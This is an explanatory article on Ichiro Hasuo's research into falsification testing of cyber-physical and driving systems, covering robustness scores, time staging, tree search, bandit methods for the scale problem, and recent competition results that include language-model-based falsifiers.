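# Ichiro Hasuo's research on falsification and testing of cyber-physical and driving systems

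## Testing as a search for a counterexample, and Hasuo's first contributions (to 2017)

Falsification is a method for testing cyber-physical systems, machines such as cars and aircraft in which digital control and physical processes interact. A program simulates a model of the machine on one input after another, using earlier results to choose inputs that come closer to breaking a precisely written requirement. An input that breaks the requirement gives engineers a concrete fault to investigate.

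Ichiro Hasuo, a computer scientist at the National Institute of Informatics in Tokyo, has published on falsification since 2015 and later began publishing on mathematical proofs of driving safety as well. He directed the ERATO Metamathematics for Systems Design project, funded by the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST). The project ran from October 2016 to March 2025, according to JST's page *HASUO Metamathematics for Systems Design*. On its website, ERATO MMSD, the group described its aim as extending formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software) to cyber-physical systems, and to the car industry in particular.

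### Why proof is hard

A proof gives stronger assurance than any test because it covers every possible input, but proofs are hard to obtain for cyber-physical systems. Engineers model these as hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps, such as gear changes, with continuous changes, such as changes in speed. Many questions about hybrid systems are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. Ernst, Hasuo and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Staging Enhancement of Hybrid System Falsification*, give the example of reachability, the question of whether a system can ever enter a certain state. Much of safety checking consists of asking whether a system can reach a dangerous state.

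Undecidability rules out a general method but not a proof about one particular car. Such a proof is difficult partly because of the car's size. Akazaki and Hasuo (2015), in *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification*, wrote that even a single component, such as an automatic transmission or an engine controller, was beyond the verification techniques of the time. Some components also lack equations to reason about. Fuel combustion, for example, is difficult to describe with differential equations, so engineers commonly represent it by a look-up table of measured values, and a proof then has to treat each entry separately. Zhang (2020), in *Hierarchical Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification*, a doctoral thesis that Hasuo supervised, adds that parts from outside suppliers may contain confidential technology and that noise from the environment is hard to capture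 in a formal model.

### The falsification problem

Falsification requires much less. It starts from a model M, which turns an input signal u into an output signal M(u), and a specification φ, a requirement written as a logical formula. The task is to find a falsifying input, or counterexample, which is an input u such that M(u) violates φ. M can be a black box because the program only has to run it and observe the output, so look-up tables and suppliers' parts cause no special trouble.

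An unsuccessful search does not prove that no counterexample exists. Akazaki, Kumazawa and Hasuo (2017), in *Causality-Aided Falsification*, accept this and describe the method as "adaptive testing", which in many real cases is the best available option. They also point out that a counterexample easily convinces engineers that something needs fixing, whereas appreciating a correctness proof takes some familiarity. If φ is the negation of a desired behaviour, the method can also be used to find an input that produces that behaviour.

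### Robustness: a score for near misses

A verdict of "true" or "false" gives a search little guidance. A drive that peaks at 60 km/h and one that peaks at 119 km/h both satisfy "speed stays below 120", though the faster drive is much closer to violating it. Falsification therefore replaces the verdict with a number, called robustness.

The requirements themselves are formulas of signal temporal logic (STL), a language for quantities that change over time, which goes back to Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*. The robustness of a formula follows from the robustness of its parts:

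- An atomic formula such as v < 120 has its margin as robustness, here 120 − v.
- For "not φ", the robustness of φ changes sign.
- For "φ and ψ", it is the minimum of the two values.
- For "φ or ψ", it is the maximum.
- For "always φ" during an interval, it is the infimum of φ's robustness over that interval, in practice the lowest value.
- For "eventually φ" during an interval, it is the supremum, in practice the highest value.

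For the requirement that the speed stay below 120 for 30 seconds, the robustness is the smallest margin below 120 during that time, so only the worst moment affects it. If the car peaks at 100, the robustness is 20. If it peaks at 125, the robustness is −5.

In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas (2009) proved the property on which the whole approach rests, for a close relative of STL. A behaviour with positive robustness satisfies the formula, and one with negative robustness violates it. If the robustness is zero, the behaviour may do either. For example, a car whose speed peaks at exactly 120 violates "v < 120" and satisfies "v ≤ 120", but the robustness is 0 in both cases. They also showed that if a signal has robustness ε > 0, every other signal that remains within ε of it satisfies the formula as well.

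The number can understate the true distance from a violation. In one of their examples, the signal is constantly 0, and the formula requires that it always lie between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. The signal could move by less than 2 in either direction without violating the formula, yet the rules give 1, because each half of the "or" has a margin of only 1. This does little harm in falsification, since the sign is still right. Alexandre Donzé and Oded Maler gave the STL version of these rules in 2010, along with a separate measure of robustness in time, based on how long a formula keeps its truth value.

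### Hill climbing, step by step

Falsification can then be treated as an optimization problem, where the search minimizes the robustness score and stops once it is negative. This is usually called hill climbing, although here the search lowers the score.

Falsification tools must first represent the input as a finite list of numbers. They usually hold each input constant between a few control points, the moments when it can change. For a car model with two pedals and five control points, the tool then has ten numbers to choose.

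Suppose the requirement is again "speed stays below 120" and the only input is the throttle. The program starts with a few inputs chosen without regard to the score, mostly at random. Say that one makes the car peak at 100, for a robustness of 20, and another, with more throttle, makes it peak at 112, for a robustness of 8. More throttle lowered the score, so the optimizer picks a new input with even more throttle, and the simulator runs the model on it. If the car now peaks at 125, the robustness is −5 and the program returns the input as a counterexample. Otherwise, the program adds the result to the earlier ones and repeats the loop until it finds a counterexample or the budget runs out. Simulation usually takes most of the time, so researchers often set the budget as a number of simulations.

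Hasuo's group mostly ran this loop in Breach, an established falsification tool by Donzé that works with models in Simulink, the industry's standard block-diagram software. Three of its optimizers recur in the experiments:

- CMA-ES draws a batch of inputs from a bell-shaped distribution, then shifts and reshapes the distribution towards the ones that scored best.
- Simulated annealing makes random changes to the current input and sometimes accepts a worse one, less and less often as the run goes on.
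- Global Nelder-Mead keeps a small set of points and repeatedly moves the worst of them past or towards the others. In Breach it also tries "corner samples", in which every control point sits at its minimum or maximum.

Breach's global Nelder-Mead uses a fixed sequence instead of random numbers, so repeated trials all end the same way. With this optimizer, 20 successes in 20 trials therefore provide no more information than one success.

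Two Simulink models also recur. One is an automatic transmission from a benchmark set that Bardh Hoxha, Houssam Abbas and Georgios Fainekos published in 2014. Its inputs are throttle (0 to 100) and brake (0 to 325), and its outputs are vehicle speed, engine rotation and current gear. Some of its requirements are easy to falsify. For example, full throttle violates "speed below 120". Full throttle is a corner sample, which is presumably why global Nelder-Mead needed only 6 seconds for this requirement in tests by Ernst and colleagues, while CMA-ES needed 27.

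The engine fuel controller comes from a powertrain benchmark of the same year by Xiaoqing Jin and colleagues. It takes the pedal angle and engine speed and outputs the air-to-fuel ratio, which should remain close to 14.7. One requirement that Ernst and colleagues tested is that, after the engine has had six seconds to settle, the ratio never stays more than 1 per cent above that value for four consecutive seconds.

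### Averaged robustness (2015)

Hasuo's first paper on the subject, written with Akazaki, changed the robustness score rather than the optimizer. Its opening example is an airbag that must open within 10 milliseconds of heavy braking. Opening after 1 millisecond is better than opening after 9.99, but the ordinary "eventually" formula gives both the same robustness, because its robustness is the highest value in the window, regardless of when that value occurs.

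Their logic, averaged STL, adds versions of the temporal operators that average over the window. Eberhart and Sprunger, in *Hybrid System Falsification and Reinforcement Learning*, lecture slides from Hasuo's group, write out the averaging explicitly. For "eventually φ" between times a and b, the positive score is

1/(b − a) · ∫ₐᵇ ρ⁺(eventually φ between a and τ) dτ,

where ρ⁺ is the ordinary robustness with negative values set to zero. In words: for every moment τ in the window, take the best value that the signal has reached by then, and average the results.

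Suppose a signal jumps from −1 to 1 at some point in a 10-second window, and the requirement is that it eventually be positive. If the jump comes at second 2, the best value so far counts as 0 for the first two seconds and as 1 for the other eight, so the average is 0.8. If the jump comes at second 8, the average is 0.2. Ordinary robustness is 1 in both cases. To falsify the requirement, the program has to find an input for which the signal never jumps, and a late jump is closer to that than an early one. The averaged score falls as the jump gets later, so the program can use it to move towards a violation even when ordinary robustness doesn't change.

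The matching negative score is −0.2 for the early jump and −0.8 for the late one. Akazaki and Hasuo keep the two scores separate because positive and negative stretches would otherwise cancel. With a single score, the late jump would get −0.6 even though the signal meets the requirement.

Similarly, "always φ until the deadline" becomes "always φ until the deadline, and preferably for some time after it". If the goal is to reach fourth gear within 4 seconds, an input that gets there after 6 seconds now scores closer to success than one that takes 9. Akazaki and Hasuo proved that the changed formula agrees with the original except for an arbitrarily small shift of the deadline, so a counterexample to one is in practice a counterexample to the other.

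They built the new score into S-TaLiRo, another falsification tool, and tried to falsify six requirements on the transmission model, with at most 1,000 simulations per trial. Both sides of the comparison used the same modified program and differed only in the formula. The table gives the hardest setting of each requirement.

| What a falsifying input had to do | Successes, ordinary STL | Successes, averaged STL |
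|---|---|---|
| Keep the engine below 2,000 rpm for 40 s | 32 of 100 | 81 of 100 |
| Hold the engine between 3,500 and 4,500 rpm for 10 s | 45 of 100 | 74 of 100 |
| Reach fourth gear within 4 s | 0 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Never stay in third gear for 1 s on end | 14 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Leave a gear within 0.8 s of shifting into it | 2 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Exceed 85 km/h within 10 s with the engine below 4,500 rpm | 12 of 20 | 12 of 20 |

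The gains were most striking on the gear requirements because ordinary robustness gives the optimizer no slope to follow there. A gear is either engaged or not, so the robustness takes only two values. Averaging made no difference to the success rate on the last requirement, where speed and engine rotation already provide a slope.

The extra computation is modest. The time to compute the score grows linearly with the length of the recorded signal, provided the signal is piecewise constant and averaged operators are not nested. Akazaki and Hasuo saw no big difference in time per simulation, which slightly understates the increase. For the 0.8-second gear requirement, the time rose from about 0.41 to 0.62 seconds, which is still small compared with the sixfold increase in successes.

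### Adding causal information (2017)

Averaging does not help when part of the input has no effect on the score. Akazaki and colleagues illustrate this with a toy program that reads a series of numbers between −1 and 1. A counter goes up by one whenever the number lies strictly between −0.2 and 0.2, and otherwise resets to zero. The requirement is that the counter never reach its maximum, so a falsifying input needs every number in that range. With six numbers, a random guess succeeds once in 15,625 tries on average. Hill climbing also does badly, because improving the earlier numbers doesn't change the final count until all the later ones are in range.

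To fix this, they supply the missing structure by hand as a Bayesian network, a diagram of events and the probabilities that link them. Here the events are formulas. For the counter, the network adds a formula for each earlier step, which is false exactly when the counter has not yet been reset. It also records that the counter cannot be at full count at one step if it fell short at the step before. Each early number now affects some formula's score, even if a late reset wipes out the final count.

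The search fits a separate statistical model, a Gaussian process, to the scores of each formula. For any untried input, the model predicts a score and its uncertainty, which together give the probability that the formula will be false. The program then picks the input whose predicted pattern of true and false formulas is closest to the pattern the network gives for a violation. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare probability distributions. A variant of this rule weights each formula by how much more likely it is to be false when the whole requirement fails.

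The variant matters for a transmission requirement that speed stay below 120 and engine rotation below 4,780, because the speed score tends to mask the engine score. Akazaki and colleagues assumed a probability of 0.1 for an engine violation and 0.01 for a speed violation, which gives the engine formula a weight of 0.817 and the speed formula a weight of 0.082. In practice, an engineer would have to provide these probabilities.

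The experiments were small, with ten trials per problem and a limit of 100 seconds per trial. On the counter problem, the same Gaussian-process search never succeeded without the network, but succeeded 7 times with it and 5 times with the variant. On a problem about aligning the peaks of four sine waves, the results were nearly equal, with 5 successes without the network, 6 with it and 5 with the variant.

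The transmission results are mixed. For the requirement just described, all three methods succeeded every time. The variant needed 13.7 simulations on average instead of 23.0, but took 25.0 seconds instead of 6.7 because it spent longer choosing each input. It could still save time on a large model that is slow to simulate. In another version of the problem, where only the engine limit could be reached in practice, the plain search succeeded 10 times and the two network versions 8 and 7 times. Akazaki and colleagues called the performance on the transmission unsatisfactory.

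The method therefore clearly succeeded only on a toy program, with a network that spelled out every intermediate goal. The paper did not cover how to obtain such a network for a real car model. Preliminary ideas included deriving the network from the program's text and learning the probabilities from sample runs, but the first requires access to the program's text, and falsification was attractive because it treats the system as a black box.

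## Building the input in stages and by tree search (from 2018)

Even when a system is a black box, a tester knows that later input cannot affect earlier behaviour. For example, what the driver does at second 20 cannot change the car's speed at second 10. In 2018 Hasuo's group began to build inputs in time order so that the search could use this fact.

### Time staging

An ordinary optimizer ignores the order of events. It treats an input as a list of numbers, such as five throttle values, and gets one score for the whole list. Suppose that speed should stay below 120 and the optimizer has tried two inputs. The first starts with heavy throttle and then eases off. The second starts gently, accelerates hard later and reaches a higher peak speed, so it scores better. The optimizer therefore moves towards the second input and loses the strong start of the first, although a strong start followed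 by hard acceleration would have beaten both. It might still find that combination by chance, but the two scores don't guide the search towards it.

Ernst and colleagues introduced time staging, which builds the input one segment at a time. The program first runs hill climbing on the opening segment alone and keeps the value with the lowest robustness. With that segment fixed, it runs hill climbing on the second, scoring the car's behaviour from the start of the run to the end of the second segment. It does the same for each remaining segment.

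Time staging makes the search much smaller. With 10 candidate values for each of 5 segments, there are 100,000 possible inputs, but time staging compares only 10 values per stage, or 50 in all. Real pedal positions vary continuously, so these figures only illustrate the reduction. The program still simulates every candidate from the beginning. Simulink can save a model's state and resume from there, but saving and loading took longer than simulating the earlier segments again.

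The risk is that the best opening leads nowhere. Write ρ(u) for the robustness that an input u produces, and u₁* for the opening segment with the lowest robustness. Keeping only u₁* loses nothing if

min over u of ρ(u) = min over u₂ of ρ(u₁* followed by u₂).

For the staged search to find a best whole input, the best opening segment must extend to one. Ernst and colleagues showed that this holds if a better opening always stays at least as good as a worse one when the same input follows both. A speed limit nearly meets this condition, since a car that is faster now will usually still be faster after the same pedal inputs. But the condition can fail if the car's speed peaks at second 4 and drops by second 6, when the segment ends, because the score still reflects the peak while the next stage starts from the lower speed. Ending the segment at the peak would fix this, so segments of equal length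 are not ideal. Ernst and colleagues left adaptive segment lengths to future work.

The condition also holds for an "eventually" requirement on a system whose output does not depend on past input. A car's output does depend on past input, but less so once the car has settled into steady driving. Ernst and colleagues regarded both cases as rules of thumb for engineers who know their model.

Their hardest speed-holding test, an example of the second case, required a falsifying input to keep the transmission model's speed between 53 and 57 from second 10 to second 30. Each trial allowed 150 simulations, which time staging divided into 30 per segment. None of the three optimizers succeeded without staging. With it, CMA-ES succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, simulated annealing in 8 and the deterministic global Nelder-Mead in all 20. Staging also cut the average time for CMA-ES from 57 to 23 seconds.

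Part of Nelder-Mead's gain may come from its corner samples. With two pedals and five control points, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to set every value to its minimum or maximum, far more than 150 simulations can cover. Staging reduces this to four combinations per segment, or 20 in total.

Staging did worse on some other problems. On the easy requirement that speed stay below 120, CMA-ES fell from 20 successes to 15 and took 52 seconds instead of 27, because it had to optimize each stage separately. Simulated annealing rose from 5 successes to 20 on the same requirement. Ernst and colleagues suggest that simulated annealing explores widely by itself and benefits from a method that keeps good early parts of the input. But its successes fell from 5 to 0 when the car had to reach 50 km/h within 10 seconds without the engine ever exceeding 2,520 rpm.

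### Tree search over input regions

Time staging fixes the first part of the input and never revises it. It therefore spends most of its effort on options that already look good (exploitation) and little on options that have barely been tried (exploration). *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Zhang, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) adds exploration with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method best known from programs that play Go.

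Their search has two layers. The upper layer chooses regions of the input space, such as "throttle in the top third, brake in the bottom fifth", and the lower layer uses hill climbing to choose exact values. Each level of the tree stands for one time segment and each branch for one region. Every node stores the lowest robustness found below it, R, and the number of times the search has visited it. One round has four steps:

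1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program follows the branch with the highest selection score, as long as it has already tried every region at the current node.
2. **Expansion.** When it reaches a node with untried regions, it picks one at random and adds it to the tree.
3. **Playout.** Hill climbing runs for 5 to 15 seconds on the whole input. Segments on the path must stay in their chosen regions, while later segments can take any value. The lowest robustness found becomes the new node's R. If it is negative, the search has found a counterexample.
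4. **Back-propagation.** Each node above takes the minimum R of its children. The minimum is the right choice because falsification needs only one bad drive, however well the others went.

A playout scores an opening by the best complete drive that hill climbing finds from it, so the search can keep an opening whose score so far is poor. If the search reaches its node limit, a final run of hill climbing searches the most promising sequence of regions for up to 300 seconds.

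The selection score comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides tries among slot machines with unknown payoffs. For a branch with n visits, below a node with N visits, it is

(1 − R/Rmax) + c·√(2 ln N / n),

where Rmax is the highest R in the tree. The first term rewards low robustness and the second rewards branches with few visits. The constant c sets the balance between them.

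Suppose a node has had 10 visits and Rmax is 50. One branch has R = 20 after 8 visits, and another has R = 40 after 2. The first branch scores 0.6 + 0.76c and the second 0.2 + 1.52c. With c = 0.2, the scores are 0.75 and 0.50, so the program follows the first branch. With c = 1, they are 1.36 and 1.72, so the program follows the second. The scores are equal when c is about 0.53.

Zhang and colleagues divided throttle into 3 ranges and brake into 5, giving 15 regions per segment and 813,616 possible nodes over five segments. The search tried only 20 to 40 of these nodes. The basic version must try all 15 regions for the first segment before going deeper, so with this budget the tree mostly guides the first two segments, and hill climbing determines the rest.

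Progressive widening, a standard MCTS technique, lets the search go deeper sooner by limiting how many children a node can have. The limit is about 0.7·N^0.85 after N visits, or 5 children after 10 visits and 9 after 20. This version also runs hill climbing before it adds a new region, then adds the region that contains the best value found instead of a random one.

### What tree search gained

Zhang and colleagues wrote one requirement to expose the weakness of plain hill climbing. It requires the car's speed to stay under 100 km/h until second 29, or to stay above 65 km/h during the last second. To violate it, the car has to exceed 100 and then brake to 65 or less by the end. If the car quickly reaches 82.5 km/h and holds that speed, both halves of the requirement have a margin of 17.5, and the score of an "or" is the larger margin. Driving faster early on lowers only the first margin and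 braking at the end lowers only the second, so neither change alone lowers the score.

The table gives successes in 10 trials, with CMA-ES, Nelder-Mead and simulated annealing in that order.

| Requirement | Random inputs | Breach alone | Basic tree search | With progressive widening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed under 100 until second 29, or above 65 in the last second | 0 | 4, 0, 0 | 7, 7, 8 | 7, 8, 7 |
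| Engine does not fall from 4,770 to 600 rpm within 1 s | 0 | 3, 0, 3 | 9, 7, 7 | 10, 10, 10 |
| Speed leaves the 53–57 band at some time after second 10 | 1 | 10, 0, 3 | 10, 10, 8 | 10, 8, 8 |
| Air-to-fuel ratio is never off by over 1 per cent for 4 s on end | 10 | 3, 0, 6 | 7, 2, 8 | 8, 6, 6 |

With ten trials, the difference between 4 and 7 could easily be chance, but the difference between 0 and 8 is very unlikely to be. Extra time doesn't explain the gains, because Breach had 900 seconds per trial and the basic tree search with Nelder-Mead had at most about 400. The small number of nodes understates how much computation the search used, since each node involved a full hill-climbing run with many simulations.

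On easier problems, the exploration often slowed the search. Plain CMA-ES held the speed between 53 and 57 in all ten trials and took 194 seconds on average, while the basic tree search with CMA-ES took 697. Plain CMA-ES scored 0 of 20 in the earlier staging experiment because of the limit of 150 simulations. With enough time, it could solve the problem on its own.

Zhang and colleagues tuned the settings separately for each optimizer across the same requirements on which they reported results, so performance on a new model could be worse. The settings clearly matter. On the speed-then-brake requirement, raising c from 0.02 to 0.5 increased simulated annealing's successes from 1 to 9. Dividing the pedal inputs more finely, from 2 × 2 to 5 × 5 regions, increased Nelder-Mead's successes from 4 to 10.

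Random inputs beat every version of both methods on the fuel-control requirement in the last row. Counterexamples to this requirement are evidently common enough to find by chance, and following the robustness score apparently led the search away from them.

### Simple inputs first

Later in 2018, Ernst, Zhang, Sedwards and Hasuo questioned whether the MCTS selection score suits falsification at all, in the preprint *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*. In a game, the search reaches winning positions many times and collects statistics on them, whereas in falsification the first success ends the search. They considered it plausible but questionable to replace those statistics with robustness.

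Their alternative, adaptive Las Vegas tree search, picks segments from a fixed set arranged in levels from coarse to fine, without the selection score or hill climbing. Level 0 holds only the extremes, which for two pedals are the four combinations of fully pressed and fully released. Level 1 sets one pedal to its midpoint and leaves the other at an extreme. Higher levels add quarters, eighths and so on, and their segments can be shorter.

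To extend an input, the program first draws a level at random. Each level starts with half the weight of the one before, so with six levels the coarsest comes up about half the time. Its weight falls as the search rules out its segments. The program then chooses with equal probability among four options:

- an untried segment;
- any segment it has tried before;
- the tried segment with the lowest robustness so far;
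- the tried segment whose best continuation had the lowest robustness.

It also abandons an input as soon as no continuation could violate the requirement.

Ernst and colleagues ran 50 trials on each of seven requirements, with at most 300 simulations per trial. The new search succeeded in all 350 trials, compared with 296 for CMA-ES in Breach and 214 for random inputs. On a powertrain requirement about how quickly the air-to-fuel ratio settles after a sharp throttle change, it averaged 3.9 simulations, while CMA-ES averaged 121 and failed in 9 of 50 trials. CMA-ES was faster on one requirement, about low speed in third gear.

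An average of 3.9 means that some of the first, crudest inputs already broke the requirement. Ernst and colleagues believe the method works because many falsification problems have a large share of falsifying inputs, so the result may reflect the benchmarks as much as the search. A fault that appears only at a precise pedal position would favour hill climbing. The experiments did not compare the method with time staging or MCTS. Revised versions of the work appeared in 2019 and 2021.

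### The ARCH competition and language models

The ARCH competition, a yearly comparison of tools for hybrid systems, has had a falsification category since 2017. Teams run their tools on shared models, and since 2021 the organizers have rechecked the submitted counterexamples when their checking software supports the model. In *ARCH-COMP 2025 Category Report*, Khandait, Lyu and colleagues (2025) added five artificially generated models because the field has few benchmarks.

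*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight tools, with ten runs per requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. One is ForeSee, the successor to the group's MCTS tool, which applies tree search to the parts of the formula instead of the input segments. The two new tools are CRLFal and GLLMPro. CRLFal uses reinforcement learning, with a neural network that builds the input step by step. The reward after each step comes from CauMon, a monitor by Zhang, Hasuo and others that measures how much the current behaviour contributes to a violation. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs.

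The table shows successes in ten runs for five requirements, with the average number of simulations per successful run in brackets. All inputs were piecewise constant.

| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | CRLFal | GLLMPro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (31) | 10 (1) |
| Fourth gear lasts at least 2.5 s | 10 (48) | 10 (40) | 10 (23) | 10 (161) |
| Speed below 50 for 8 s if the engine stays below 3,000 rpm | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 10 (53) | 9 (317) |
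| Air-to-fuel ratio settles after a sharp throttle change | 0 | 10 (2.5) | no result | 10 (1.3) |
| Distance rule for a line of five cars | 10 (37) | 10 (52) | 10 (5) | 7 (251) |

Khandait and colleagues don't name a winner, since the tools differ widely and some teams tuned theirs for each requirement. GLLMPro's results vary the most. It found an input that violated the speed limit on its first attempt, but did worse than random inputs on the gear and distance requirements.

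Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak (2026), in *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*, help explain this pattern. Their tool, LLM-Falsifier, gives a language model the formula, the names and ranges of the inputs, and the last ten attempts. Each attempt is listed with its score, some output values, and the moment that determined the robustness. The model proposes one new input, the simulator runs it, and the loop repeats.

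With GPT-5 mini and a limit of 100 simulations, the tool beat the best 2025 results on 12 of 21 competition requirements and tied on two. For six requirements, the first simulation was a counterexample in every run. When a smaller model was given only numbered inputs and scores, it needed 25.2 simulations on average to break the 20-second speed limit and failed in one of ten runs. When it was given the formula and names such as "throttle" and "brake", it needed 1.4 on average and never failed. The model can infer from the names that full throttle and no braking make a car fast.

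Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues say it is essentially impossible for a purely numerical optimizer to find a counterexample on the first simulation. But a search that starts with extremes can come close. The Las Vegas search needed 8.5 simulations on average for the easier 30-second version of the speed limit. The benchmarks have also been public for years, so a language model may have been trained on them. It would not have that advantage on a manufacturer's private model.

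The language model did poorly where names were of little help. It never falsified two of the four gear requirements, where the score has plateaus. On a neural-network controller for a levitating magnet, it succeeded in one of ten runs, while random inputs succeeded every time, taking 38.6 simulations on average.

Its proposals are also slow to generate. Each step with GPT-5 mini took 81.8 seconds on the transmission model, whereas 150 simulations of that model took about a minute or less in the 2018 staging tests. The approach therefore makes most sense for models that are slow to simulate.

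## When one signal hides another in the score (from 2019)

Time staging and tree search over inputs both rely on the robustness score to separate promising inputs from poor ones. The score becomes unreliable for this when a requirement combines quantities of very different sizes, such as engine rotation in the thousands and speed in the tens.

### The scale problem

Take the requirement that whenever the engine turns faster than 4,000 rpm, the car's speed exceeds 20 km/h. Put differently, at every moment either the engine is at 4,000 rpm or less, or the speed is above 20. An "or" takes the larger of its two margins, so the robustness is the lowest value during the drive of

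max(4000 − rpm, speed − 20).

At 3,000 rpm and 25 km/h, the margins are 1,000 and 5, so the value is 1,000. If the car slows to 21 km/h while the engine stays at 3,000 rpm, it comes closer to breaking the requirement, but the value is still 1,000, so it doesn't guide the optimizer toward lower speeds. If engineers measure engine rotation per hour, the 1,000 becomes 60,000, although the car hasn't changed.

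Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem. It also affects "and", but in the opposite direction. "And" takes the smaller margin, so the signal with small numbers tends to hide the one with large numbers.

The problem matters in practice because most industrial requirements have the form "trigger implies response", meaning that whenever some event occurs, a countermeasure must follow. This is logically equivalent to "no trigger, or a response", so every such requirement contains an "or". The trigger and the response often concern different quantities.

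Replacing the maximum with another operation doesn't obviously help. With a sum, for example, slowing from 25 to 21 km/h would change the value from 1,005 to 1,001, which is hardly noticeable. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed set of operations would avoid the problem.

### Treating the two halves as a bandit problem

Their solution is to keep the two numbers separate. The program treats the two halves of the formula as two slot machines in a multi-armed bandit problem. In each round, it picks one half and uses hill climbing to lower that half's robustness. The hill climbing uses only the results of earlier rounds on the same half, so the program in effect switches between two separate searches.

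To decide which half deserves the next round, the program needs a reward. The raw drop in robustness would bring the scale problem back, since a drop of 100 rpm would count for more than a drop of 6 km/h. Zhang and colleagues therefore use the relative drop, which they call the hill-climbing gain:

gain = (first robustness − latest robustness) / first robustness.

If the engine half has gone from 1,000 to 900, its gain is 0.1. If the speed half has gone from 10 to 4, its gain is 0.6, so the program will mostly work on speed. The units cancel, so the gain is still 0.1 if the engine half is measured in rotations per hour and goes from 60,000 to 54,000. The formal definition uses the highest robustness seen so far instead of the first, but with CMA-ES the two are the same because the value never rises from one round to the next.

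Zhang and colleagues tried two standard rules for choosing a half. The ε-greedy rule picks the half with the higher gain, except in a small share of rounds, when it picks at random. UCB1 adds a bonus for halves that have been tried only a few times, as the selection score in tree search does. UCB1 performed slightly better, and the results below are for that version.

The method is simplest when "and" joins the parts of a requirement. A requirement that speed and engine rotation both stay below their limits fails as soon as either one goes over, so the program can search for a violation of each limit separately.

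For "or", both halves have to fail at the same moment. A drive with a fast engine at second 20 and a slow car at second 2 breaks neither the rule nor any law of driving. The program therefore scores one half only at moments when the other half is already false. Suppose the car stays below 20 km/h for the first three seconds, while the engine peaks at 3,500 rpm. Later the engine exceeds 4,000 rpm, but only at speeds of 60 km/h or more. The two scores are:

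- **Engine half:** 4000 − 3500 = 500, counting only the three slow seconds.
- **Speed half:** 60 − 20 = 40, counting only the time above 4,000 rpm.

If either score becomes negative, then at some moment the engine is fast while the car is slow, which is a counterexample. The program can produce one by revving the engine harder at the start or by slowing the car later, and the gains show which approach is making progress.

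This only works if each half is fairly easy to break by itself. If the engine never exceeded 4,000 rpm, there would be no moments at which to score the speed half, so hill climbing would have no score to guide it.

### Results on ordinary and rescaled benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues built the method on top of Breach and compared it with Breach alone, using CMA-ES in both. They started from 11 requirements on the transmission, the fuel controller and a levitating magnet, then varied a constant in each to get 60 requirements of different difficulty. They ran each method 30 times per requirement, for up to 600 seconds per run.

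Breach alone succeeded in about 72 per cent of all trials and the bandit method in about 89 per cent. The average number of successes rose for all 11 groups of requirements, but by very different amounts. When the car had to stay below both a speed limit and an engine limit, the average rose from 14.1 to 28.2 out of 30. For the fuel controller in normal mode, it rose only from 14.4 to 16.4.

A second experiment tested the scale problem directly. Zhang and colleagues multiplied one output of the model by a constant and adjusted the limit in the requirement to match, so the same drives break the requirement as before and only the numbers change. The table gives the average number of successes in 30 trials for each group of five requirements. The team rescaled speed in the first two groups and the deviation of the air-to-fuel ratio in the third.

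| Requirement | Method | × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 100 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In third gear, speed is above a limit | Breach | 30.0 | 20.2 | 15.4 | – | 19.8 |
| | Bandit | 29.4 | 29.2 | 28.2 | – | 29.4 |
| Speed below 133–137 and engine below 4,780 rpm | Breach | 29.6 | 11.2 | 0.4 | – | 0.2 |
| | Bandit | 29.4 | 28.0 | 27.6 | – | 28.0 |
| In normal mode, air-to-fuel ratio is close to its target | Breach | – | 14.4 | 16.6 | 5.2 | 4.8 |
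| | Bandit | – | 16.4 | 17.8 | 17.0 | 15.0 |

The choice of units strongly affects Breach's performance but hardly affects the bandit method's. The effect is clearest in the second group, where Breach goes from succeeding almost every time to almost never.

That group also shows why engineers can't simply rescale all signals to a similar size. Multiplying speed by 10 raises its limit from 135 to 1,350, closer to the engine limit of 4,780, but Breach then did much worse than with the original units. Zhang and colleagues found that no input could push the engine past 4,780 rpm in this setting, so only the speed limit could be broken. If the car is at 110 km/h and the engine at 4,700 rpm, the margins are 25 and 80, and "and" correctly takes the smaller one, which is the speed margin. After rescaling, the speed margin is 250, so "and" takes the engine margin instead, and Breach tries to break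 a limit that it can't.

Multiplying speed by 0.01 helps for the same reason, since it makes the speed margin almost always the smaller one. With that scale, Breach did as well as the bandit method. The best scale therefore makes the score reflect the half that can be violated, and engineers would have to know in advance which half that is.

Zhang and colleagues say that the ordinary benchmarks do not have the scale problem, and they attribute the gains there to better exploration. This is only partly convincing, because the largest gain came on the combined speed and engine requirement, where they themselves say the scale problem occurs.

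### QB-Robustness

The bandit method handles only a single "and" or "or" joining two parts, but a rule such as "in fourth gear with the throttle above 50, speed exceeds 40" has three. In 2021 Hasuo's group extended the approach to longer formulas with ForeSee, the tool that later entered the ARCH competition.

ForeSee uses a new score called QB-Robustness, which is quantitative for one chosen part of the formula and Boolean (true or false) for the rest. To calculate it, the program first needs a path through the formula. At each "and" or "or", the path selects one part, then a part of that part, until it reaches a single comparison such as speed < 130. The score follows these rules:

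- A single comparison has its usual margin.
- For "and", the score is that of the chosen part if all the other parts are true, and −∞ if any of them is false.
- For "or", the score is that of the chosen part if all the other parts are false, and +∞ if any of them is true.
- "Not", "always" and "eventually" work as they do for ordinary robustness.

The program never compares margins from two different parts, so their units can't interfere. For a two-part "or" that must always hold, the rules give the same score as the bandit method, because moments when the other half is true count as +∞ and cannot be the lowest.

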